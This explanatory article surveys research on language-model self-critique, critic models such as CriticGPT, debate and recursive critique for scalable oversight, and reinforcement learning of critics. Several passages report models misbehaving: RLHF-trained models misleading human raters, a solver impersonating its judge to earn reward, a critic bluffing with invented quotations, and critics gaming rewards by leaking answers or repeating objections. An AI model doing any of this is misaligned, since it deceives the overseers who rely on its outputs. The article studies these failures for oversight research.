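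The paper's evidence that self-critique failed to help is stronger than its evidence of serious harm. Some of the prompts told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. A later version of GPT-4 scored 91.5% on GSM8K at first and 91.0% after a prompt that asked only whether the answer was correct, a difference of one question in 200. The score of Llama 2, a weaker model, still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% over two rounds with that prompt.

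Huang and colleagues also explained the gain in *Self-Refine* on the task of writing text with given words. The first prompt did not clearly include the requirement to use all the words, whereas the feedback prompt had the model identify any that were missing. The critique therefore supplied an instruction that should have been in the first prompt. With the original prompts, GPT-3.5's coverage of the words rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the researchers put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before any critique and fell to 75.1% after the critique loop.

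### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had already used a similar loop for a different purpose. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless chatbot without asking people to label harmful answers. They gave a model prompts designed to provoke such answers, asked it to identify what was harmful or illegal in its reply, and then asked it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. In one example, the model's first reply agreed to help the user hack a neighbour's wifi. Its critique was that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy, and its rewritten reply advised against the idea.

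The model critiqued and revised its answer to each prompt four times. Each critique was based on one of 16 written principles, picked at random. The revised answers then became training data for another model.

Bai and colleagues also tried asking directly for a rewrite, without a critique. A model trained on human preferences scored both kinds of revision for harmlessness. Revisions written after a critique scored higher for smaller models, but the critique made no noticeable difference for larger ones, up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. The request to remove harmful content probably accounted for most of this improvement, since it already specified what to change. The team kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

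The conditions suited revision unusually well. The prompts were meant to provoke bad answers, so most first answers needed changing and few good ones could be made worse. Even so, helpfulness scores fell from round to round while harmlessness scores rose.

### Telling the model what is missing

All these models predate reasoning models. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law essays and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. The models had up to four chances to revise, either alone or with a list of the criteria they had failed.

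| Model | First answer | After revising alone | After hearing which criteria it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Revising alone changed little, though results varied by field. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, gained 7.8 points in law. Two further tests help explain the gap between the last two columns. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it was shown the whole checklist but not told which items it had failed. When models were told about only half of the criteria, they addressed those and made much less progress on the rest.

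The last column is not a forecast of what a good critic could achieve, because Lee and colleagues built the checklist for most problems from a reference answer, so a criterion can give away part of the solution. Some failed criteria may also be points that the marker wanted but a reasonable author would have left out. *Seq@K* (2026) proposes reporting success after such privileged feedback as a separate measure, alongside success over independent attempts, which at least distinguishes it from unaided revision.

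### The experiment on newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues repeated the test without an answer key in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) and got better results than Huang and colleagues. The table shows some of their results, with fix and break rates calculated from the published shares of answers that changed. In SAT puzzles, the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula holds. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions.

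| Model and test | Before | After | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |

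DeepSeek's gain is less impressive than it looks, because it changed nearly two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with. Gemini's result is more encouraging. It rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one, though it also left most of its errors uncorrected.

Revision worked best where a proposed answer was easy to check. Across BBEH problem types, ratings of how easily answers could be checked correlated at 0.65 with the average gain. That fits the planning results, where self-critique helped once the critic had explicit rules to apply to each action. For SAT, however, the models reconsidered their answers without writing a separate critique, so the 18-point gain is evidence that reconsidering helps, not that written critiques do. The study also has no comparison with a fresh attempt or a majority vote.

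### Three ways a round can fail

**The critic misses the fault.** In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted faults in good answers and asked models to improve them. In one example, a database command meant to delete only inactive accounts is missing that condition, so it deletes every account. Without a hint, Gemini 3 Flash failed to repair 15% of such omissions.

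A model told to find problems in its own correct answer can replace it with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75. Told to find problems, it said that four yogurts last two days and therefore cost $2.50 a day, which was true and already part of its first answer. It then multiplied by 15 instead of 30 and changed its answer to $37.50.

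**The reviser fails to use a correct objection.** In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program told models exactly how many words to add or remove. When the program asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for 20 more words, the model's typical revision was no longer than the draft.

That last failure has nearly disappeared from the best models on simple tasks. The same study tested 19 models on writing to an exact length, putting given words in given places and following combinations of similar rules. Each model could revise up to eight times and received a complete list of violations each time. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied every rule in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but Qwen3.7 Plus did so in only 69.0% and the smallest model in 17.4%. Failed runs often returned to a draft that the program had already rejected. Size was not the only factor, since Llama 3.1 8B outperformed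 three other small models by at least 42 points when they revised the same drafts to an exact length.

Models can fail to use a good objection, especially on harder problems. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answers, with worked solutions where they existed, and had it explain each mistake without revealing the answer. Models then retried only the questions they had got wrong, up to ten times. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15–25 points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the sound feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3–8 points. In multiple-choice tests, models often kept choosing one or two options they had already been told were wrong.

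The team ruled out several obvious explanations, including overconfidence and familiarity with the subject. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding any the model had already tried helped, but did not close the gap.

Depending on the test, between 63% and 100% of the errors Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds came from resisting clear and accurate feedback. These percentages cover only the errors that remained, not all failed revisions. By the tenth round, the model has already fixed the errors that a good explanation could easily fix, so those left will largely be the ones that are hard to correct with feedback. The 100% figure is also based on only a handful of errors, because the AIME set has just 30 problems.

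Capable models working alone seem to struggle mainly because they miss faults in their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on *RefineBench* more than doubled when it was told what to look for, and rose again when it was told what it had failed. The quality of the critic also limited GPT-5 on OmniMath, a set of hard maths problems. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) reports that GPT-5 reached 82.8% with feedback on whether its answers were correct, but 74.5% with feedback from the weaker GPT-5 mini. Sometimes a model lacks the fact it needs to spot a fault, and the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that self-criticism can't supply it.

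In an early study, Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in maths and code by hand and also traced more of them to the critic than to the reviser, but for a different reason. The critique put the error in the wrong place in 33% of the failures and suggested a bad fix in 61%, while the reviser mishandled good advice in only 6%. Those critiques all raised an objection, whereas ChatGPT raised none in 94% of maths cases.

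False alarms did the most visible damage in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but Claude Haiku 4.5's results on BBEH show that revision can still spoil as many right answers as it fixes wrong ones. False alarms are a smaller problem for Gemini 3 Pro. On the open questions in BBEH, it changed 0.4% of all answers from right to wrong and left 17.3% wrong. These figures don't show how many of the remaining errors it missed and how many it noticed but failed to fix.

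### When a model judges the revision

Essays and conversations have no answer key, so researchers often ask another model whether a revision is better. Such judges can reward the wrong change. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash revise answers with and without a user's objection to a planted fault. It fixed 95.6% of the faults with the objection and 86.3% without it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the revision written without the objection in 37.8% of pairs and the one written with it in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties.

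Many of those choices may be defensible, because both versions had often fixed the fault. The researchers therefore looked at the 205 pairs in which only the version written with the objection had fixed it. The judge chose that version in just 54.6% of them. When it instead compared the original answers with the corrupted ones, which differed in little besides the fault, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time. The judge probably did worse on the revisions because a rewrite changes many things at once. Revisions written without the objection contained relatively more changes of style, and the judge seems to have given these too much weight.

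Earlier studies found that model judges also favour longer answers and their own writing. A result in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even the order or presentation of two texts may matter. GPT-5 answered the same prompt repeatedly until two successive answers were similar, then compared the last answer with the first. It judged the last one better in 75 of 100 trials, although it had not critiqued or revised any answers. Stopping at a similar pair may have favoured slightly better answers, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large advantage.

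This casts some doubt on the preference scores in *Self-Refine*, which used GPT-4 instead of human judges for part of the evaluation. GPT-4's reported agreement with human preferences ranged from 68% for acronyms to 82% for sentiment reversal.

Using the same model to revise and to judge is also a problem, because it tends to overlook the same faults in both roles. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by a smaller model, in which only one revision had fixed the fault. Gemini picked the right one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same fault unaided, and 72.2% when it had needed the user's objection to fix it.

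## CriticGPT: critiques that help people judge code

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a chatbot's answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Training then shifts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly, so it in effect rewards any fault the raters overlook.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this by giving people a few minutes to judge whether an answer was right. After RLHF, people's approval rate for wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems, although the models had not improved at either task.

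OpenAI built CriticGPT to point out faults in ChatGPT's code to the people rating it. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler and harder for raters to spot.

### An earlier test on summaries

OpenAI had already tried the idea on an easier task. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate human-written critiques. Labellers then read summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed every fault they could find. Some of them also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. Labellers with this help listed about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer.

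A longer list of objections could mean that people had accepted false alarms. To check, the researchers had labellers write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labellers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' objections to be valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labellers, so the share of false alarms barely rose. Most of the additional objections were minor, but people also found more of the serious faults.

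The help also changed labellers' ratings, which are what matter for training. Labellers found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries with help and 54% without it. Their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 with help and 5.6 without.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain the faults it can detect. They had the model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first, the model gave a yes-or-no judgement of whether each summary had a flaw. In the second, it wrote an objection to each summary, and people rated how serious the objection was. Choosing by the yes-or-no judgements gave better summaries than choosing by the objections, and this gap was no smaller in larger models. The model apparently had some information about flaws that it didn't put into words.

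That interpretation is plausible but not certain. The researchers point out that a model can make a yes-or-no judgement from clues such as writing style, without identifying any particular fault. The gap also went the other way on two artificial tasks, adding large numbers and answering reading questions. In later work on code, McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so a critic can evidently find faults that a yes-or-no detector misses.

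### Training a critic on planted bugs

CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family. Unlike the model that criticised summaries, it learned from people's rankings of critiques:

1. A contractor plants a subtle bug in ChatGPT's code, as in the earlier example of the shared list, and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
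3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scores each one on whether it caught the bug, missed anything serious, or included a nitpick or a false alarm, and also gives it an overall rating.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
5. The critic practises writing critiques, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards those that the reward model scores highly.

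The study uses planted bugs because people judge critiques unreliably when they don't know what is wrong with the code. They may be unable to check a confident claim about an obscure library, and they won't mark a critique down for missing a bug that they also missed. A contractor who planted the bug knows at least one thing that a good critique has to mention.

Agreement between raters supports this. Two contractors comparing the same pair of critiques often disagreed about which was better when they saw only an ordinary ChatGPT answer. They agreed much more often when the code had a planted bug and they could read its description. Critics trained only on unaltered code also did far worse, although OpenAI used GPT-4 instead of people as the rater for this comparison.

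A drawback of planting bugs is that they differ from the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself. The planted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to find, than the bugs raters had caught in ChatGPT's normal output. CriticGPT learned not to mention some types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

### Choosing how many objections to raise

On naturally occurring bugs, a critic trained this way made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but was sometimes less thorough. OpenAI therefore added a search step, which generates 28 critiques of each answer and picks one.

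Each objection in a critique is attached to a highlighted passage of code. The search makes the critic begin by highlighting a passage, and generates four possible critiques from there. It keeps the two with the highest reward scores and makes the critic extend each with another highlight, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The search then picks the one with the highest value of

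reward score + w × number of highlighted passages,

where w is a number that OpenAI can set.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short critique highlights two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while a long one highlights five and scores 0.4. If w is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search picks the short critique. If w is 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one. A higher w means fewer missed faults (higher recall) but more false alarms and nitpicks (lower precision).

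McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tried four values of w, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five highlights, and used the version with four for most of their results. Changing w doesn't require retraining the critic. But they don't know which value would produce the best training data for ChatGPT, because collecting ratings and training a separate model for each value was too expensive.

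### What CriticGPT achieved

On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the bugs. The contractors it was compared with had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to contractors writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They add that some people could surely do better than the model.

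This test suited CriticGPT, which had trained on bugs of the same kind. Its advantage was smaller on naturally occurring bugs, the ones that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's answers:

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unassisted contractor | 62.8% |
| Contractor helped by CriticGPT against an unassisted contractor | 60.4% |
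| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The table also shows why OpenAI's best-known figure, 63%, is reported for two different comparisons. The paper's abstract gives it as the rate at which people preferred model-written critiques to human ones, while OpenAI's web post gives it as the rate at which they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Both are correct, because the two results round to the same number.

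Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could change anything in it. They often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and had fewer false alarms and nitpicks, though still more than critiques by people working alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) count this as a case where the team did no better than the AI alone. That is fair for thoroughness and overall preference, but it leaves out the human's main contribution, which was to reduce false alarms.

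CriticGPT also found problems in answers that a rater had called "flawless". The team ran it, without the search step, on such answers from ChatGPT training data, most of which weren't code. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating was that low only 6% of the time.

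The gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critiques helped people see problems, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably already worse than average. The paper also doesn't report an independent check that the lower ratings were deserved. Even so, a tool that points to answers with a one-in-four chance of a serious problem is useful for deciding which to recheck.

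### Does the help lead to better judgements?

Most of these results concern the quality of the critiques. McAleese and colleagues also tested more directly whether critiques help people judge code. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a programming-contest problem passed the tests, without running the code. Reading a critique of each solution didn't help them significantly. The critic was an early version without the search step, and the researchers suspect it was at a disadvantage because they had generated many solutions to find pairs that would be hard for people to tell apart, but only one critique per solution.

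Other kinds of AI help can make people worse at the cases where an overseer is most needed. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about topics such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe actions. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale. On questions that the model got wrong when working alone, the majority answer of three unassisted people was right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for people who saw the candidates. On questions that the model got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the help. Overall accuracy barely changed, so reporting only the average would have hidden the problem. The researchers did not treat these differences as proof that the help caused the errors, but the pattern is consistent with people relying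 on the model.

What the AI shows people seems to matter a lot. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model that was right 87.7% of the time, and handed the cases it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people could see the search results and quotations the model had found. When they also saw the model's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. The evidence stopped helping as people gained practice.

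Nobody has run this comparison on critiques of code. But an objection is a kind of verdict, so the fact-checking results suggest that it should come with something the reader can test, such as an input that makes the program fail.

### Training a model with a critic in the loop

OpenAI did not test whether ChatGPT improved when its raters used CriticGPT. The team acknowledged that catching more bugs might not lead to better training data if critics introduce consistent biases of their own. The code was also short, with no projects spread over several files, unlike the code changes that OpenAI's later Codex reviewer has to deal with. False alarms and nitpicks were still common, and raters sometimes made mistakes because they believed them. (Later work on mathematical proofs has tried to have other models check a critic's claims.)

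*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment close to the missing one, but with an AI judge in place of human raters. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right, and its votes were the only reward. In one version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge voted. The same model played solver and critic, and kept learning in both roles.

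| Reward for the solver | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who reads a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic had only a small effect on peak accuracy, but it also prevented a later decline. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

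However, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong, so it did not become an honest reviewer. By late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and some of its critiques picked at ambiguities in the wording of the problem. In early runs with no word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every case because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words kept this under control, though they may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

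Preliminary runs with a critic that didn't keep learning did no better than runs with no critic. If that also holds with human raters, developers would have to keep retraining a tool like CriticGPT as the model it criticises changes.

### Letting someone answer the critic

CriticGPT has no opponent to dispute its false alarms. By contrast, debate has two models defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments in front of a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise advanced AI, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

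The most impressive result with human judges comes from a set-up that favours debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters had read a short story that the judges had not. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after reading a debate and 60% without one. Part of the gain must come from learning what was in the story, since they also did better after hearing from a single adviser.

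Two later experiments compared judges' answers before and after they read the arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known topics in science and technology, and made sure that about half of the judges started with a false belief.

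| Experiment | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two options. In the same study, combining the votes of several judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

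The single adviser is a weak baseline for debate, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time, but it does show how people react to a false objection that nobody answers. When Rahman and colleagues' adviser correctly disagreed with a judge, the judge ended up with the right answer 74.7% of the time (the fix rate, in the terms used for revision). When it wrongly disagreed with a judge who was right, the judge gave up the right answer 50.7% of the time (the break rate). With these rates, an adviser that always disagreed would do more harm than good once judges were right more than about 60% of the time.

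Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the forced dishonesty. One model solved coding or logic problems and defended its own answer, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of models, an AI judge gave better verdicts after hearing both the solver and the critic than after hearing the solver alone. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them.

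Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference in that study, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. But Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped when they made the judge weaker. By then, their critic had learned to bluff by inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when training has taught the critic to win than when it simply assesses the answer.

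### Criticising the critique

Another way to deal with a doubtful critique is to have someone criticise it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether this makes judging easier. At the first level, a person reads two answers to a multiple-choice question, writes a critique and chooses an answer. At the second level, someone else reads the same answers and two critiques of them. The third level adds two critiques of the critiques. The table shows how often people chose the right answer.

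| Who wrote the material, and subject | No material | Two answers | Plus critiques | Plus critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| People, English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, English | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

When people judged other people's work, accuracy rose at every level. Extra effort at each level explains some of the gain, but a majority vote among seven independent answers, which takes about as much work as the third level, was only 85.9% accurate in maths and 57.0% in English. The third level's advantage over a vote among three second-level judgements was much smaller, at 2.6 points in maths and 4.2 in English, which is only two or three of the 64 questions in each set.

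The results are less encouraging when people judge an AI that is better at the task than they are. Almost all of the improvement in their accuracy came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding its critiques, and then its critiques of those critiques, moved accuracy up or down by a few points with no clear pattern. In 10 of 12 comparisons, some of which used a smaller model, people still did slightly better than the AI text they had just read, so they were not simply copying it.

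Models on their own gained little from the extra levels. Qwen2.5 14B usually kept the right answer when both answers it read were right, and chose correctly 55.5% of the time when only one was. When both were wrong, it found the right answer in 1.1% of cases.

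## Critics trained on whether the revision gets better

OpenAI trained CriticGPT on contractors' rankings of critiques, so its reward depended on how good a critique looked to the contractors. In several other methods, a reviser acts on the critique and the critic earns a reward if the work improves, without a person judging the critique itself.

One reason to train critics on whether the revision gets better is that they can inflate a score based only on the critique's text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for covering the points people had raised in their critiques. It learned to write far more objections, which raised its reward but worsened its benchmark results. When the reward instead balanced recall against precision, the model eventually learned to repeat the same objection over and over.

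### The reward and its loopholes

In its simplest form, the reward is

quality of the revision − quality of the draft.

The critic's reward is the quality of the revision minus the quality of the draft. For a maths problem, quality is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the critic gets 1 when the reviser fixes a wrong answer, −1 when the reviser breaks a right one, and 0 otherwise. The average reward over many problems is (1 − p)f − pb, where p is the share of drafts that are right, f is the share of wrong drafts the reviser fixes, and b is the share of right drafts the reviser breaks. This average is the change in accuracy from one round of critique and revision. Subtracting the draft's quality doesn't change which critique of that draft gets the highest reward, because the draft's quality is fixed before the critic writes. Some methods skip the subtraction and reward only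 the quality of the revision.

The easiest way to earn this reward is to give the correct answer. Suppose a draft gives $37.50 for a problem whose answer is $75. A critic can write "the answer is $75" and collect the full reward for supplying the answer rather than critiquing the draft. Its text wouldn't help a person find the error, and the method would fail on problems that the critic can't solve. If the critic sees the answer key during training, it doesn't have to learn to solve the problems either.

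One variant of the training method in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) deletes any objection that contains the reference answer, unless the draft already contained it. This prevents a critic from supplying the answer outright, but it could still write that the correct answer is twice the draft's.

Telling critics not to reveal the answer also helps, at least when they aren't rewarded for revealing it. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had another model check critiques on two of their tasks for leaks, and it found them in at most 5%. But revisers could receive up to nine critiques per problem. If 5% of critiques leaked the answer, independently of one another, about 37% of problems with nine critiques would have at least one leak.

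A critic can also get credit it hasn't earned, because a reviser may correct an answer simply by trying again. Comparing several critiques of the same draft reduces this problem, since the reviser gets an extra attempt with each one.

### Why a critic also has to learn to judge

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained small Qwen2.5 models to critique maths solutions, while keeping a separate reviser fixed. When they rewarded the critic for the quality of the revision, or for its improvement over the draft, the critic became too cautious. The reviser broke correct solutions less often, but it fixed wrong ones hardly any more often.

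Another reward scheme gave the critic 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one and nothing if the final answer was wrong. This made the critic too aggressive. It helped to fix more wrong answers but didn't lower the break rate. The likely reason is that the critic lost only 0.2 by spoiling a right answer but gained 1 by fixing a wrong one.

None of these rewards directly marked the critic's verdict on the draft. As training went on, each improved the critic's judgement of either right drafts or wrong ones and worsened its judgement of the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages:

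1. The critic judges each step of a solution and the final answer. It earns 1 if its verdict on the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The reviser plays no part.
2. The critic earns a reward when the revised answer is right, plus a smaller one when its verdict on the draft is correct. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from the critic that came out of the first stage.

The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The "revision only" critic uses CTRL, an earlier method that rewards the critic for the reviser's success.

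| Test | No critic | Revision only | Two stages | Correct verdicts, revision only | Correct verdicts, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.74% | 53.86% | 58.40% | 71.42% | 85.20% |
| GSM8K | 75.66% | 81.35% | 87.72% | 83.44% | 90.43% |
| AQuA | 63.39% | 64.96% | 65.75% | 71.66% | 78.09% |

The paper's main result is an average gain of 9.02 points over using no critic. Revision-only training gave about 5.1 of those points, and the two-stage method added about 3.9 more. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, the gain was six more correct answers out of 254. On two tests outside the training data, the average gain was 5.70 points.

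Extra attempts don't seem to explain the gain on MATH. Xi and colleagues also trained the author model directly on the maths problems, without a critic, and took a majority vote over 12 of its answers. This scored 56.75%, lower than the model's score with a single draft, critique and revision using the two-stage critic.

In another of their tests, the improvement does look like the effect of trying again. They paired the critics with a reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, on the science and maths questions in TheoremQA. Its accuracy rose from 21.63% to 30.38% with the two-stage critic, and to 29.75% with a critic that had only learned to imitate example critiques. The imitating critic's verdicts were correct just 24.38% of the time. Approving every draft would have been correct nearly as often, so this critic's objections can hardly have produced the eight-point gain.

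Other projects have combined the two kinds of reward. *RefCritic* (2025) did so for mathematics, and *ProCrit* (2026) for detecting sarcasm in posts with images and text. *ReCrit* (2026) applies a similar idea to the model that receives the criticism. It gives separate rewards for fixing a wrong answer, breaking a right one, keeping a right one and leaving a wrong one unchanged.

### Better at writing code, no better at choosing it

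In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded critiques only for their verdicts. They started with the usual training for code-writing models, which rewards code that passes tests, and replaced a fifth of the tasks with programs to judge. For each program, the model wrote a critique ending in "True" or "False" and earned a reward of 1 if that verdict was correct.

The mixed training made the models better at coding. Qwen3-4B averaged 44.8 over several coding benchmarks before training, 45.7 after ordinary training and 47.2 after the mixed training. For Qwen3-8B, the same three averages were 48.0, 49.8 and 51.5. One of the benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, was also used to choose which version of the model to keep, so its score is probably inflated. But Qwen3-4B also gained on most of the other coding tests, and it scored 52.8 on logic puzzles, against 48.8 after ordinary training.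 Training only on critiques left its coding average at 44.5, slightly below where it started.

The researchers then tried to use the model's new skill to choose between programs, but this didn't improve the results. For each LiveCodeBench problem, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote ten programs and 64 critiques of each. The researchers picked the program with the most "True" verdicts and broke ties in favour of the one whose critiques had needed the least thinking.

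Ruan and colleagues argue that critique training improves the reasoning a model does before it answers, but that the model can't reliably judge its program once only the finished program is left, as earlier studies of self-critique had found. The first claim is plausible and fits their observation that the trained model reasons at greater length. The second is less convincing, because critique training had rewarded the model for judging finished programs without seeing their author's reasoning.

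The training details suggest other explanations. The programs came from a different model, whose mistakes may be easier for Qwen3-4B to notice than its own. A program counted as "True" if it passed more than 80% of its tests, so the critic learned to approve some programs with bugs. Using 64 votes can average out random errors in judgement, but not a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

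The critiques may also have been worse than the verdicts. In *EnGRICH*, a method for training models that compare two answers, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that when there are only two options, a bad critique can easily end in the right choice, and training then reinforces the bad critique. A "True" or "False" verdict is just as easy to get right by luck. They use a second model, trained on human critiques, to check whether the critique covers the right points and gets them right.

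### The same critique with different revisers

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) used model judges to study critiques of writing. They changed either the critic or the reviser, keeping everything else the same, on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a set of writing assignments. The table shows four of their nine comparisons, scored on a ten-point scale.

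| What changed | Rated quality of the critique | How well the revision followed it | Gain in the text's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 critic, 8B → 32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Llama critic, 8B → 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3 reviser, 8B → 32B | same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
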